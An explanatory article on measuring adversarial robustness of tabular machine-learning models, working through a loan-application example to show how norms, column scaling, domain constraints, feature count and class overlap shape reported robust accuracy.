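# Measuring adversarial robustness on high-dimensional, noisy tabular data, and how the perturbation budget shapes the result

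## What a robustness score on tabular data measures

Adversarial robustness is how well a machine-learning model keeps its predictions correct when someone deliberately makes small changes to its input. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, within set limits, to make the model misclassify it. Researchers first studied such examples in image recognition, and most of the methods still come from that field. In tabular data, such as loan applications, patient records or logs of network traffic, each row describes one case and each column, or feature, records one property of it. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies of attacks on models trained on tabular data and dates the first general-purpose work to 2019.

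A robustness score summarizes the outcome of such attacks as one number, usually a percentage. The number depends on both the model and what the evaluator allowed the attacker to do.

### A loan application with five columns

Suppose a bank trains a model to predict whether a borrower will repay or default. The model correctly predicts that one applicant will default. The applicant then changes three entries.

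| Column | Original | Changed | Range in the bank's data | Change after rescaling to 0–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual income (numerical) | $42,000 | $43,200 | $10,000 to $130,000 | +0.01 |
| Loan amount (numerical) | $15,000 | $14,500 | $1,000 to $41,000 | −0.0125 |
| Open credit accounts (whole number) | 4 | 3 | 0 to 20 | −0.05 |
| Owns a home (yes/no) | no | no | | 0 |
| Purpose (car, medical, education) | car | car | | 0 |

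The model now predicts repayment, so the changed row is an adversarial example. In symbols, let x be the original row, y its true label, f the model and x′ the changed row. Then x′ is an adversarial example if

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y.

The double bars stand for the size of the change, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the evaluation allows. The threat model is the full statement of what the attacker may change and by how much, and what the attacker knows about the model.

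Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered rows that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly no matter what change the attacker makes within the budget. If a model classifies 850 of 1,000 applications correctly, and 510 of those stay correct under every allowed change, its clean accuracy is 85% and its robust accuracy is 51%. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) call accuracy on the changed rows "adversarial accuracy" in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*.

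Other papers report the attack success rate, the share of attacks that end in a wrong prediction. If the attacker starts only from the 850 correctly classified applications, that rate is 340 out of 850, or 40%. The remaining 60% is the share of correct predictions that stay correct under attack, which differs from the 51%. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that success rate and robust accuracy add up to 100% only if both are calculated on correctly classified inputs alone.

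At a budget of zero, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy. Robust accuracy never rises as the budget grows, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. A robustness curve plots robust accuracy against the budget, ε.

### How rescaling changes the meaning of a budget

A norm is the rule for measuring a change. L∞ is the largest change to any one column, L2 is the Euclidean length (the square root of the summed squares), and L0 is the number of columns changed. He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, give formulas for all three on table rows. For the loan application in its original units:

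- L∞ = 1,200
- L2 = √(1,200² + 500² + 1²) ≈ 1,300
- L0 = 3

Most evaluators rescale the columns first. One common method subtracts each column's minimum and divides by the width of its range, so that every value lies between 0 and 1. The same three edits then measure:

- L∞ = 0.05
- L2 = √(0.01² + 0.0125² + 0.05²) = 0.0525
- L0 = 3

When the changes are measured in dollars and accounts, income determines the L∞ size and the closed account is lost to rounding. After rescaling, the closed account determines the L∞ size and makes up about 91% of the squared length. Only the L0 size is the same in both lists.

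The changes a budget allows also depend on how the columns are scaled. In the original units, an L∞ budget of 0.1 lets the applicant change income by up to ten cents. On columns rescaled to 0–1, it allows changes of up to $12,000 in income, $4,000 in the loan and two accounts. Standardisation subtracts each column's mean and divides by its standard deviation. If the standard deviations are $24,000, $8,000 and 3 accounts, the same budget allows changes of up to $2,400, $800 and 0.3 accounts, so in practice the number of accounts cannot change.

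Published benchmarks scale columns differently before applying the budget. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) rescales numerical columns to 0–1 and tests budgets from 0 to 1. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses an L∞ budget of 0.1 on standardised columns. The two results for ε = 0.1 therefore involve attackers of different strength. On columns rescaled to 0–1, an L∞ budget of 1 lets the attacker move a numerical value from one end of its range to the other, which is effectively no limit.

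The range can also depend on a single row. If one applicant with an income of $1,210,000 joins the bank's data, the income range becomes ten times as wide, and a budget of 0.1 now permits a change of $120,000 for every applicant. *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models* (2022) argues more generally that using one distance for columns with different ranges and distributions gives misleading conclusions, and proposes limits based on each column's percentiles instead.

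Categories raise another difficulty because models usually receive them in one-hot encoding, which gives each possible value its own column of zeros and ones. Changing the loan's purpose from "car" to "medical" turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. This is one edit on the form, but its L0 size is 2, its L2 size is √2 and its L∞ size is 1. Any L∞ budget below 1 therefore rules out every valid change of category, even one an applicant could easily make.

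### Why a budget for images does not carry over, and what constraints add

In image research, human perception justifies a small perturbation budget. Every pixel is a number on the same fixed scale, and a person still recognizes a cat in a slightly altered picture. The true label therefore stays the same, so a model that changes its prediction has made a mistake.

Columns in a table have no such common scale, and people don't perceive a row the way they perceive a picture. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, ask whether changing a transaction from $200 to $201 is imperceptible, and whether changing the device from an Android phone to an iPhone is. Neither question has a clear answer. They add that imperceptibility may not matter, because a fraudster who gets a $2,000 transaction past the detector has succeeded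 whether or not the edit was small. They therefore prefer to set the budget by what the change costs the attacker.

The true label is also less certain to stay the same. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of an applicant whose employment status changes from "employed" to "unemployed". Only one column differs, yet the applicant may now be a worse risk, in which case a refusal would be right. Researchers disagree about whether such cases should count as attacks. Kireev and colleagues drop the requirement that the label stay the same, because they consider any feasible change that gets the attacker what they want to be a threat. Their argument is persuasive for fraud, where the attacker misreports a fact, but weaker where the fact itself changes, because an applicant who actually closes an account and borrows less may have become a better borrower.

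Small changes still have some claim to attention. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, note that in critical systems human staff may check entries by hand and catch conspicuous ones. They keep an L2 budget, but they also require the changed row to be possible. If Ω stands for the rules that a valid row must satisfy, the attacker may use a change δ only if

‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ satisfies Ω.

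These rules are the domain constraints. Some columns are fixed. A borrower can misstate an income but cannot edit the credit bureau's records. Other columns accept only certain values, so the number of accounts must be whole and exactly one loan purpose must apply. Rules may also link columns. On a table of real loans, Zeng and colleagues require the monthly instalment to equal the amount calculated from the loan amount, interest rate and term. A row that breaks a rule may never reach the model. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) describes a monitoring system that quarantines and rejects such rows.

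A deliberately simple model shows what constraints do to the answer. Let the bank compute a score from the rescaled columns,

score = 2 × income − 3 × loan − 4 × accounts + constant,

and predict repayment when the score is above zero. Suppose the original application scores −0.24. The edits in the table raise the score by 0.02 + 0.0375 + 0.2 = 0.2575, which is just enough to flip the prediction.

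With an L∞ budget of 0.03 and no constraints, the attacker can raise the score by at most (2 + 3 + 4) × 0.03 = 0.27, which is enough to flip the prediction. But that attack needs 3.4 open accounts. If accounts must be whole numbers, the budget is too small to close even one, and the other two columns can raise the score by only (2 + 3) × 0.03 = 0.15, which doesn't flip the prediction. The whole-number rule therefore changes the result for this row from "not robust" to "robust", with the same model and budget.

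### Noise and chosen changes

In this field, "noise" can mean feature noise, label noise or irrelevant features. Feature noise is random error in the recorded values, as when a clerk types $42,000 for an income of $41,300. Label noise is a wrong class label, such as a repaid loan that the bank has on file as a default. Wrong labels can distort training, and they corrupt the scoring because a correct prediction then counts as an error. Irrelevant features are columns that carry no information about the label, such as the last digit of an application number. A model may still give such a column weight because of chance patterns in its training data, and an attacker who is allowed to edit the column can exploit that weight.

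The attacker picks the change to make the model fail, so it is not noise in any of these senses. In the loan example, suppose that random error moves each of the three scored columns up or down by 0.05, with both directions equally likely. Two of the eight possible combinations raise the score by more than 0.24, so random error of this size flips the prediction a quarter of the time, while an attacker with the same budget flips it every time. Good accuracy under random error is therefore weak evidence of robust accuracy.

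Random noise is a useful baseline. In their 2025 benchmark, He et al. compared it with five attacks and found that one, the Carlini and Wagner attack, sometimes barely outperformed it on numerical tables. In those cases, a high score against that attack would have been weak evidence that a model was robust.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Exact verification is one of two ways to find out whether a prediction survives every allowed change. It computes the answer, which takes one line of arithmetic for the loan model. At a budget of 0.02, even with no constraints, the score can rise by at most 9 × 0.02 = 0.18, so no allowed change flips the prediction. Neural networks and large collections of decision trees have no such short formula, and verifying them exactly can take a great deal of computation.

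Most evaluators therefore run attacks and report empirical robustness, the robust accuracy that remains after those attacks. Finding a valid adversarial example proves that the model is not robust on that row, but an attack can fail even when such an example exists. At a budget of 0.05, an attack that edits only income raises the loan score by 0.1 and fails, although changing all three columns could raise it by 0.45. Failed searches can therefore make empirical robustness too high but never too low, provided the evaluator counts only valid rows as successes. Counting invalid rows, such as one with 3.4 accounts, can push the figure below the true value for valid rows.

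The gap can be very large. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto and colleagues tested a neural network called RLN on data about botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. The model classified 97.8% of the unaltered rows correctly. A gradient attack, which follows the slope of the model's error to find a damaging direction, left that figure unchanged. A search attack, which breeds and selects candidate rows in rounds, lowered it to 94.0% after 100 rounds and to zero after 1,000. The model and the perturbation budget stayed the same throughout, while the search effort, meaning the computation given to the attack, changed.

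Their results also contain a sign that the attack's search was incomplete. On loan data, the robust accuracy of another network, STG, was 38.5% at a budget of 1 and 48.9% at a budget of 5. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, so the attack at the larger budget must have missed some adversarial examples.

Sometimes an attack fails because it cannot run properly. XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, has no slope for a gradient attack to follow. Zeng and colleagues therefore judge its robustness by attacks that need only the model's outputs, and do not treat their gradient results on it as estimates of robustness.

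### The choices behind a reported score

Anyone who reports a robust accuracy has chosen, openly or by default, how to scale the columns, which norm, budget and constraints to use, which rows to attack and how hard to search. Zeng and colleagues conclude that robustness is a property of the evaluation protocol as well as of the model. On one of their fraud datasets, the model that ranked first under an unconstrained attack ranked last once they discarded the invalid rows.

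The choice of which rows to attack is the easiest to overlook. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto and colleagues attack only the class that matters to a defender, such as botnet traffic or loans that should be refused, and only the rows that the model already classifies correctly. This is sensible because nobody disguises legitimate traffic as an attack. But botnet rows make up only 0.7% of the botnet dataset, so the score describes a very small part of the table. The score also doesn't count false alarms. A useless model that flagged every row as botnet traffic would reach 100% clean and 100% robust accuracy on the attacked class.

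The budget and the search effort affect models differently. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) reports that the budget ε drastically changes the robustness of conventional tabular models. More rounds of search mattered mainly on one dataset of web addresses, and for XGBoost and random forests, which are both built from decision trees. Using the same number of rounds for every model may therefore test some much less thoroughly than others. Similarly, the same ε can permit a very different total change in a table with five columns than in one with five hundred.

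## How the number of features changes what a budget allows

Suppose an attacker changes every column of a row by the same amount, a. The L∞ size of that change is a, however many columns the row has. The L2 size is the square root of a² added up d times, where d is the number of columns, and that comes to a√d. Other norms follow the same pattern. The Lp norm raises the size of each change to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root, which gives (d × a^p)^(1/p) = a × d^(1/p). An Lp budget therefore has room for the same even change as an L∞ budget of ε_∞ if

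ε_p = ε_∞ × d^(1/p).

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) use this conversion for images in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. The conversion keeps the typical change per pixel the same at any image size. They show that it also keeps the ratio of the image's L2 length to the change's L2 length constant, because natural images have about the same average squared pixel value at any resolution.

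The ratio argument also holds for standardised columns, where the average squared length of a row equals d, but not for one-hot columns. A categorical feature with 50 possible values takes up 50 columns, but on a 0–1 scale it always adds 1 to the row's squared length. Splitting the feature into more categories therefore raises d and the converted L2 budget without changing the row's length.

### One budget on five tables

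*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto et al.) sets an L2 budget of 0.5 for all four of its datasets, which have between 28 and 756 features. The same group's benchmark, *TabularBench* (2024), adds a malware dataset with 24,222 features. The table applies the conversion to these five feature counts.

| Data | Features (d) | Change per feature if an L2 budget of 0.5 is spread evenly | L2 size of a change of 0.05 in every feature | L2 budget with room for 0.094 in every feature |
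|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 28 | 0.094 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Phishing web addresses | 63 | 0.063 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Intensive-care patients | 186 | 0.037 | 0.68 | 1.29 |
| Botnet traffic | 756 | 0.018 | 1.37 | 2.60 |
| Malware | 24,222 | 0.003 | 7.78 | 14.7 |

The bank's income column spans $120,000. An L2 budget spread evenly across all features allows income to change by about $11,300 in a table with 28 features and about $390 in one with 24,222. An L∞ budget of 0.05 allows income to change by $6,000 in both tables, but the largest total change it allows, measured in L2 distance, is about thirty times greater in the larger table.

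An attacker doesn't have to divide an L2 budget evenly among the columns. With a budget of 0.5, the attacker can use all of it on income and move that column by $60,000, whether the table has 28 columns or 24,222. The same budget could instead move four columns by 0.25 each, since 4 × 0.25² = 0.5². An L∞ budget, however, limits each column separately.

How the two budgets compare also depends on the number of columns, d. When d is 100, a change of 0.05 in every column has an L2 size of exactly 0.5, the full L2 budget. With fewthan 100 columns, the L2 attacker can make every change the L∞ attacker can, plus others, so true robust accuracy is no higher under the L2 budget than under the L∞ budget. Above 100 columns, each attacker can make some changes that the other cannot, and which budget gives lower robust accuracy depends on the model.

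### How far an attacker can move a linear score

The bank's model is a linear classifier: it predicts from the sign of a weighted sum of the columns plus a constant. If w holds the weights and the attacker changes the row by δ, the score moves by

w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + w_dδ_d.

Under an L∞ budget of ε, the attacker does best by moving every column the full distance ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Column i then adds ε|wᵢ| to the score, and the total increase is ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights.

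Under an L2 budget, the shift is at most ε‖w‖₂, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The attacker reaches this limit by changing each column in proportion to its weight, δ = εw/‖w‖₂.

An L0 budget of k lets the attacker change any k columns to any values within their ranges. On a 0–1 scale, changing a column with a positive weight can raise the score by at most wᵢ(1 − xᵢ), and changing one with a negative weight can raise it by at most |wᵢ|xᵢ. The most the attacker can raise the score is the sum of the k largest of these amounts.

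Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, derive the L∞ and L2 results from a single rule. An Lp budget can move a linear prediction by up to ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. A change that flips a linear classifier's prediction therefore exists exactly when

ε‖w‖_q ≥ |score|,

as Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025) state in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*.

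The bank's weights are 2, −3 and −4, so ‖w‖₁ = 9 and ‖w‖₂ = √29 ≈ 5.39. If fractional accounts are allowed, flipping the applicant's score of −0.24 takes an L∞ budget of 0.24/9 ≈ 0.027 or an L2 budget of 0.24/5.39 ≈ 0.045. Under L0, changing any one column is enough. Raising income to the top of its range adds 1.47 to the score, cutting the loan to the minimum adds 1.05, and closing all four accounts adds 0.80. The accounts column has the largest weight in magnitude but adds the least because this applicant has only four accounts to close.

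### Many small weights or a few large ones

The effect of a wider table on these shifts depends on how the model distributes its weights. Suppose the d columns are standardised and uncorrelated, and every weight has size 1/√d. Then ‖w‖₂ = 1, so the scores have a standard deviation of 1 at any width, while ‖w‖₁ = √d. An L2 budget of 0.5 therefore moves the score by 0.5 in every table, but an L∞ budget of 0.05 moves it by 0.05√d, which is 0.26 with 28 features and 7.78 with 24,222.

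If the scores also follow a bell curve centred on zero, the L2 attacker can flip 38% of predictions regardless of the number of features. The L∞ attacker can flip 21% with 28 features, 31% with 63, 50% with 186, 83% with 756 and practically all with 24,222.

Suppose instead that the model gives four columns a weight of 0.5 each and ignores the rest. ‖w‖₂ is still 1, so the L2 attacker still flips 38% of predictions. But ‖w‖₁ is now 2, so the L∞ attacker can move the score by only 0.1, which flips 8% of predictions however many other columns there are. With the same L∞ budget and 756 features, the attacker flips 83% of the earlier model's predictions.

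Extra columns therefore make a linear model more vulnerable only if the model gives them weight, but irrelevant features can get weight by chance. If we add 700 irrelevant columns to the four-column model and each picks up a weight of 0.01, the sum of absolute weights rises from 2 to 9, so the L∞ attacker's largest shift goes from 0.1 to 0.45. The L2 length of the weights rises only from 1 to about 1.03, so the L2 attacker gains almost nothing. A modeller inspecting the new weights one at a time would probably dismiss each as too small to matter.

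An attacker gains from many small weights because every change pushes the score in the same direction, while random errors mostly cancel. This is why linear classifiers withstand random noise larger than adversarial changes by a factor of order √d, where d is the number of features (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*).

Useful columns can make a model less robust, just as irrelevant ones can, even while they make it more accurate. Ribeiro and Schön describe a regression with m features that each carry a weak signal. The best predictor gives each feature a weight of 1/√m, and its squared error without an attack falls as 1/m. Under an L∞ attack with a fixed budget, its squared error grows at least in proportion to m.

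Under L2, more columns can instead make a model more robust. When a table has more columns than training rows, many sets of weights fit the training data exactly, and a common choice is the set with the smallest L2 length. For uncorrelated columns of equal variance, Ribeiro and Schön show that this length shrinks as columns are added. They conjecture that the sum of absolute weights does not shrink, and their simulations support this.

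Even this result depends on scaling. Dividing every input by √m keeps the average L2 length of a row constant and multiplies the fitted weights by √m. The predictions stay the same, but for a fixed budget, the L2 length of the weights now levels off as m grows instead of shrinking, and the sum of absolute weights grows as √m. Ribeiro and Schön prove for L2 that dividing the inputs by a factor has the same effect as multiplying the budget by that factor. To interpret a claim that more features make a model less robust, readers therefore need to know both the norm and the scaling.

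### The √d result for neural networks

A neural network behaves almost like a linear model when the change to its inputs is small enough. The gradient g of its loss (the slope of its error with respect to each input) takes the place of the weights, so an attack with budget ε_p raises the loss by about ε_p‖g‖_q.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues calculate how this product grows in a network that has not yet been trained. The usual method of setting random starting weights makes their variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs, so a typical entry of the gradient has size 1/√d. The norm ‖g‖_q then grows as d^(1/q) × d^(−1/2). Multiplying by the converted budget, which grows as d^(1/p), gives

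d^(1/p) × d^(1/q) × d^(−1/2) = √d,

because 1/p + 1/q = 1. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted in 2015 that vulnerability would grow in proportion to d itself. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trace the difference to the starting weights, which shrink as inputs are added.

This result depends on the budget conversion. Under L∞, the budget stays fixed and all the growth comes from the gradient norm. Under L2, the gradient norm does not grow, so the √d comes entirely from the larger budget. If an evaluator keeps the L2 budget at 0.5 regardless of the number of features, the formula gives no growth.

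The proof also needs several assumptions:

- The network consists of layers of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, and half of them are switched off regardless of the weights.
- The weights average zero, have the variance described above, and are independent between layers and uncorrelated within a unit.
- Every input connects to the output through the same pattern of paths.

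Training breaks the theorem's assumptions about the weights, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues treat their formulas as order-of-magnitude estimates and test them on trained networks. On resized images, the √d growth persisted after ordinary training but disappeared after strong adversarial training. The theorem does not cover decision trees, and a tabular network that has learned to ignore most of its columns may behave more like the four-column model above than like an untrained network.

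Other proofs for random networks give the same scale. In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) prove that when each layer is much narrower than the one before, most inputs have an adversarial example at an L2 distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, whatever the distribution of the data. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) reaches the same scale for attackers restricted to certain lower-dimensional subspaces. Ignoring constants, this distance is 19% of a row's L2 norm with 28 features and 0.6% with 24,222. In standardised columns, though, the norm is itself about √d, so the absolute distance hardly changes with the number of features.

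Simon-Gabriel and colleagues attribute the growth to the classifiers, not the data. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) also finds that higher-resolution images are easier to attack, but leaves open whether the cause is the architecture or the way high-dimensional geometry interacts with the data.

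Vilucchio and colleagues instead shrink the budget as the number of features, d, grows, so that in the limit the attack neither fails on almost every row nor flips every label. Their features have variance 1/d, so on standardised columns their rule keeps the L2 budget constant and cuts the L∞ budget in proportion to 1/√d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues keep the L∞ budget constant and raise the L2 budget in proportion to √d. If the number of features rises from 28 to 756, an L∞ budget of 0.05 stays at 0.05 under Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' rule and falls to about 0.01 under Vilucchio and colleagues' rule.

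Both rules convert between norms in the same way at a given width, but they differ by a factor of √d in how they scale a budget from one width to another. The image rule suits an attacker who can falsify every column by a certain amount. The rule of Vilucchio and colleagues is mathematically convenient, but it would be a poor test of whether wide tables are easier to attack, because it adjusts the budget to keep the difficulty roughly constant.

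### Columns that cannot change a little

The arithmetic so far applies only when every column can change by a small amount. On a 0–1 scale, flipping a yes/no column changes it by 1, which moves the row an L2 distance of 1. Changing a one-hot category, such as the loan's purpose, moves it √2. An L2 budget of 0.5 allows neither change, however many columns the table has. Flipping k yes/no columns moves the row √k, so a budget of 2 allows at most four flips.

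Simonetto and colleagues chose L2 because they consider it suitable for both numerical and categorical features. L2 can measure both kinds of change, but on columns scaled from 0 to 1, their budget of 0.5 would in effect prevent an attack from changing any yes/no answer or one-hot category.

Standardising the columns makes flipping a yes/no value use more of the budget. The standard deviation of a yes/no column is √(s(1 − s)), where s is the share of rows with a "yes". This is never more than 0.5, so a flip, which changes the raw value by 1, changes the standardised value by at least 2. If only 1% of rows have a "yes", the change is about 10. The rarer one of the two answers is, the more of the budget a flip uses, even when the attacker could make it by ticking a box.

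Whether a change fits the budget also depends on the encoding. If the bank stored the three loan purposes in a single column as 0, 0.5 and 1, changing "car" to "medical" would change the value by 0.5 and just fit the budget. The applicant would be making the same edit, but its measured size would depend on the arbitrary order and spacing of the codes.

Whole-number columns fall in between. Adding or removing one account is a step of 0.05, so an L2 budget of 0.5 allows up to ten such steps. A column that runs from 0 to 2 has steps of 0.5, so a single step uses the whole budget.

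Frozen columns also leave more of the budget for the columns that can still change. Suppose 700 of a table's 756 features are yes/no columns. On a 0–1 scale, an L2 budget of 0.5 is too small to flip any of them, so the attacker can change only the other 56. An even split then allows a change of 0.5/√56 ≈ 0.067 in each, compared with 0.018 if all 756 could change. Columns that the domain constraints fix have the same effect. For an even split of the budget, d is therefore the number of columns the attacker can change.

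### Which comparisons each norm distorts

A fixed L∞ budget limits the change to each column, so it allows a larger total change on wider tables. Models on wide tables therefore look less robust than they would if the total change were held equal. This bias is large when a model spreads its weight over many columns, and it can vanish when a few columns decide the prediction. If the threat being tested is someone misstating every column by up to 5% of its range, the larger total is part of that threat and needs no correction.

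A fixed L2 budget does the opposite, making wide tables look more robust than they would if the allowed change per column stayed the same. It also makes tables of mostly yes/no columns and categories look more robust, whatever their width. On the malware data in *TabularBench*, no model with standard training lost more than two percentage points of accuracy under attack. *TabularBench* attributes this to the dataset's very large number of features and to constraints that each involve most of them. A small L2 budget would also make the attack harder, because spread evenly it allows a change of only about 0.003 per feature.

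With a fixed L0 budget, whether more features make a model easier or harder to attack depends on the model. Daniely and Schacham describe a linear classifier with weights no larger than 1/√d, inputs between −1 and 1 and a score of at least 1. Changing one column shifts the score by at most 2/√d, so flipping the prediction takes at least √d/2 columns. That is at least 3 columns with 28 features, 14 with 756 and 78 with 24,222, so an attacker limited to three columns could not flip any prediction on the two wider tables. This protection disappears if a few columns carry most of the weight.

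Setting the L0 budget as a share of the columns reverses the comparison. A budget of 10% allows changes to two columns in the loan data and 2,422 in the malware data, far more than the minimum of 78 that the example requires.

Converting budgets with ε_p = ε_∞ × d^(1/p) does not remove these distortions, because the converted budgets match only for changes spread evenly over all the columns. With 756 features, an L∞ budget of 0.05 converts to an L2 budget of 1.37. Both budgets can move the score of the equal-weight model by up to 1.37. In the four-column model, the L∞ budget can move the score by only 0.1, while the L2 budget can still move it by 1.37. The converted L2 budget allows every change that the L∞ budget allows, so true robust accuracy cannot be higher under the L2 budget.

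Comparing models on a single table, with one scaling and one budget, avoids the problem of differing feature counts, but the result still depends on the norm. The equal-weight model and the four-column model are equally robust under L2, but the four-column model is far more robust under L∞.

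## How noise and class overlap limit achievable robustness

The calculations so far measured how far an attacker could shift a particular model's predictions. It is also possible to calculate the highest robust accuracy that any model could reach on a given kind of data. If borrowers who default and borrowers who repay have similar incomes and debts, even the best model misclassifies some of them, and it misclassifies more when an attacker can alter the entries.

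### Two classes with noisy columns

Suppose half the rows belong to class +1 and half to class −1. Column j has mean μ_j in class +1 and −μ_j in class −1. Every value also contains independent Gaussian feature noise with standard deviation σ. The vector μ is the signal, and a column with μ_j = 0 is an irrelevant feature.

Without an attacker, the best classifier adds up the columns with weights μ_j and predicts +1 when the sum is positive. For a row of class +1, the sum has mean ‖μ‖₂² and standard deviation σ‖μ‖₂, so

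best clean accuracy = Φ(‖μ‖₂/σ),

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t.

An L2 attacker with budget ε can lower this sum by at most ε‖μ‖₂. The spread stays the same, which gives

best robust accuracy under L2 = Φ((‖μ‖₂ − ε)/σ).

To see that no other classifier can do better, let the attacker move every row a distance ε straight towards the other class's mean. The classifier then receives rows from two Gaussians that lie closer together, and the best possible accuracy on those rows is given by the formula above. Accuracy falls to chance when ε reaches half the distance between the class means (*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, 2020), because the two classes then coincide.

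An L∞ attacker can shift each column separately. A column with |μ_j| > ε keeps a signal of |μ_j| − ε. A column with |μ_j| ≤ ε ends up with the same distribution in both classes and carries no information at all. Therefore

best robust accuracy under L∞ = Φ(√(Σ(|μ_j| − ε)²)/σ),

where the sum covers only the columns with |μ_j| > ε.

Both formulas are special cases of a theorem in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* by Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), who describe the weak features as "completely erased". The theorem also allows correlated noise and establishes that a linear classifier is always optimal in this model. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) shows that the best linear weights under L∞ are found by shrinking each μ_j towards zero by ε and dropping the columns that reach zero.

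More feature noise lowers both clean and robust accuracy. If ‖μ‖₂ = 2 and the L2 budget is 0.5, raising σ from 1 to 1.5 cuts the best clean accuracy from 97.7% to 90.9% and the best robust accuracy from 93.3% to 84.1%. An L∞ attacker can erase column j exactly when |μ_j| ≤ ε, regardless of σ.

### Two tables with the same clean accuracy

Two hypothetical tables both have σ = 1. The first has 100 weak columns, each with a mean of 0.2, and the second has one strong column with a mean of 2. Both have ‖μ‖₂ = 2, so the best clean accuracy is the same.

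| What happens to the rows | Best accuracy, 100 weak columns | Best accuracy, one strong column |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Random noise of standard deviation 0.2 in every column | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| L2 attack, budget 0.5 | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| L∞ attack, budget 0.05 | 93.3% | 97.4% |
| L∞ attack, budget 0.1 | 84.1% | 97.1% |
| L∞ attack, budget 0.2 | 50.0% | 96.4% |

At an L∞ budget of 0.2, no model can exceed 50% accuracy under attack on the first table, whatever its architecture, training method or amount of training data. A model that always predicts the same class reaches 50% because the two classes are equally common. If 90% of the rows belonged to one class, always predicting that class would give 90% accuracy under any attack.

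An L0 budget reverses the robustness ranking of the two tables. On the second table, an attacker who can rewrite one column destroys the only signal and reduces accuracy to 50%. On the first table, a simple majority vote over the signs of the 100 columns still classifies about 90% of rows correctly after the attacker rewrites any one column. *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (2021) describes a way to remove the signal from many columns with few changes. The attacker replaces just enough values to give each column the same distribution in both classes. On the first table this means rewriting about 8% of the values, so changing an average of eight columns per row removes all information about the class.

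The tie under L2 depends on how the columns are scaled. σ is the noise within one class, but standardisation divides by the standard deviation over both classes together, √(σ² + μ_j²), which is 1.02 for a weak column and 2.24 for the strong one. An L2 budget of 0.5 on standardised columns therefore allows a change of 0.51 on the original scale in the first table and 1.12 in the second, and the best robust accuracies become 93.2% and 81.1%.

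### Pairs of rows that no classifier can get right

Classes in real tables are rarely normally distributed, but the main theorem of Bhagoji and colleagues applies to any two equally common classes, whatever their distributions. It rests on the fact that a classifier must give each row a single label. If an attacker can change the row of a borrower who repaid and the row of one who defaulted into the same third row, the classifier will be wrong about one of the two borrowers.

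The limit depends on how many pairs of rows from opposite classes can be perturbed to the same point, using each row only once. Suppose a table has ten rows in each class and at most six such pairs. Any classifier then makes at least six errors in 20 rows, so robust accuracy cannot exceed 70%. The theorem guarantees that some classifier reaches this limit, although it may be nothing like a model that anyone would train.

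The name "optimal transport" refers to the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. In this case a pair costs nothing if its two rows can meet and 1 if they cannot. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, give a simpler proof and write the result as

lowest possible error under attack = ½(1 − D_ε).

D_ε is the smallest achievable share of pairs whose rows lie more than 2ε apart. The threshold is 2ε because the attacker can move each row by up to ε. In the example with 20 rows, D_ε is 0.4 and the lowest error is 30%. If every row has a partner within 2ε, D_ε is zero and no classifier can beat chance.

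Domain constraints can raise this limit. With an L∞ budget of 0.03, two loan applications that differ only in listing four and five open accounts can both be changed to 4.5. Under the whole-number rule, they cannot be changed to the same value, so a classifier can get both right. The version by Bhagoji and colleagues handles such cases because it depends only on whether the two sets of allowed changes overlap.

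All these limits rest on a definition of robustness in which a prediction is wrong if it differs from the original row's label. Pydi and Jog contrast this definition with one that compares the prediction with the true label of the changed row. Under that second definition, a model that always predicted the true label would score 100% at any budget. The limits therefore suit falsified entries better than real changes in a borrower's finances.

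Researchers have also tried to derive limits on robustness from concentration of measure, the tendency of points in many high-dimensional distributions to lie close to any set of reasonable size, including the set of inputs a classifier gets wrong. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) shows that in the two-Gaussian model this approach gives a limit that is too high. The calculation assumes the most favourable placement of the classifier's errors, which is far from the boundary between the classes, whereas a sensible classifier makes most of its errors near that boundary.

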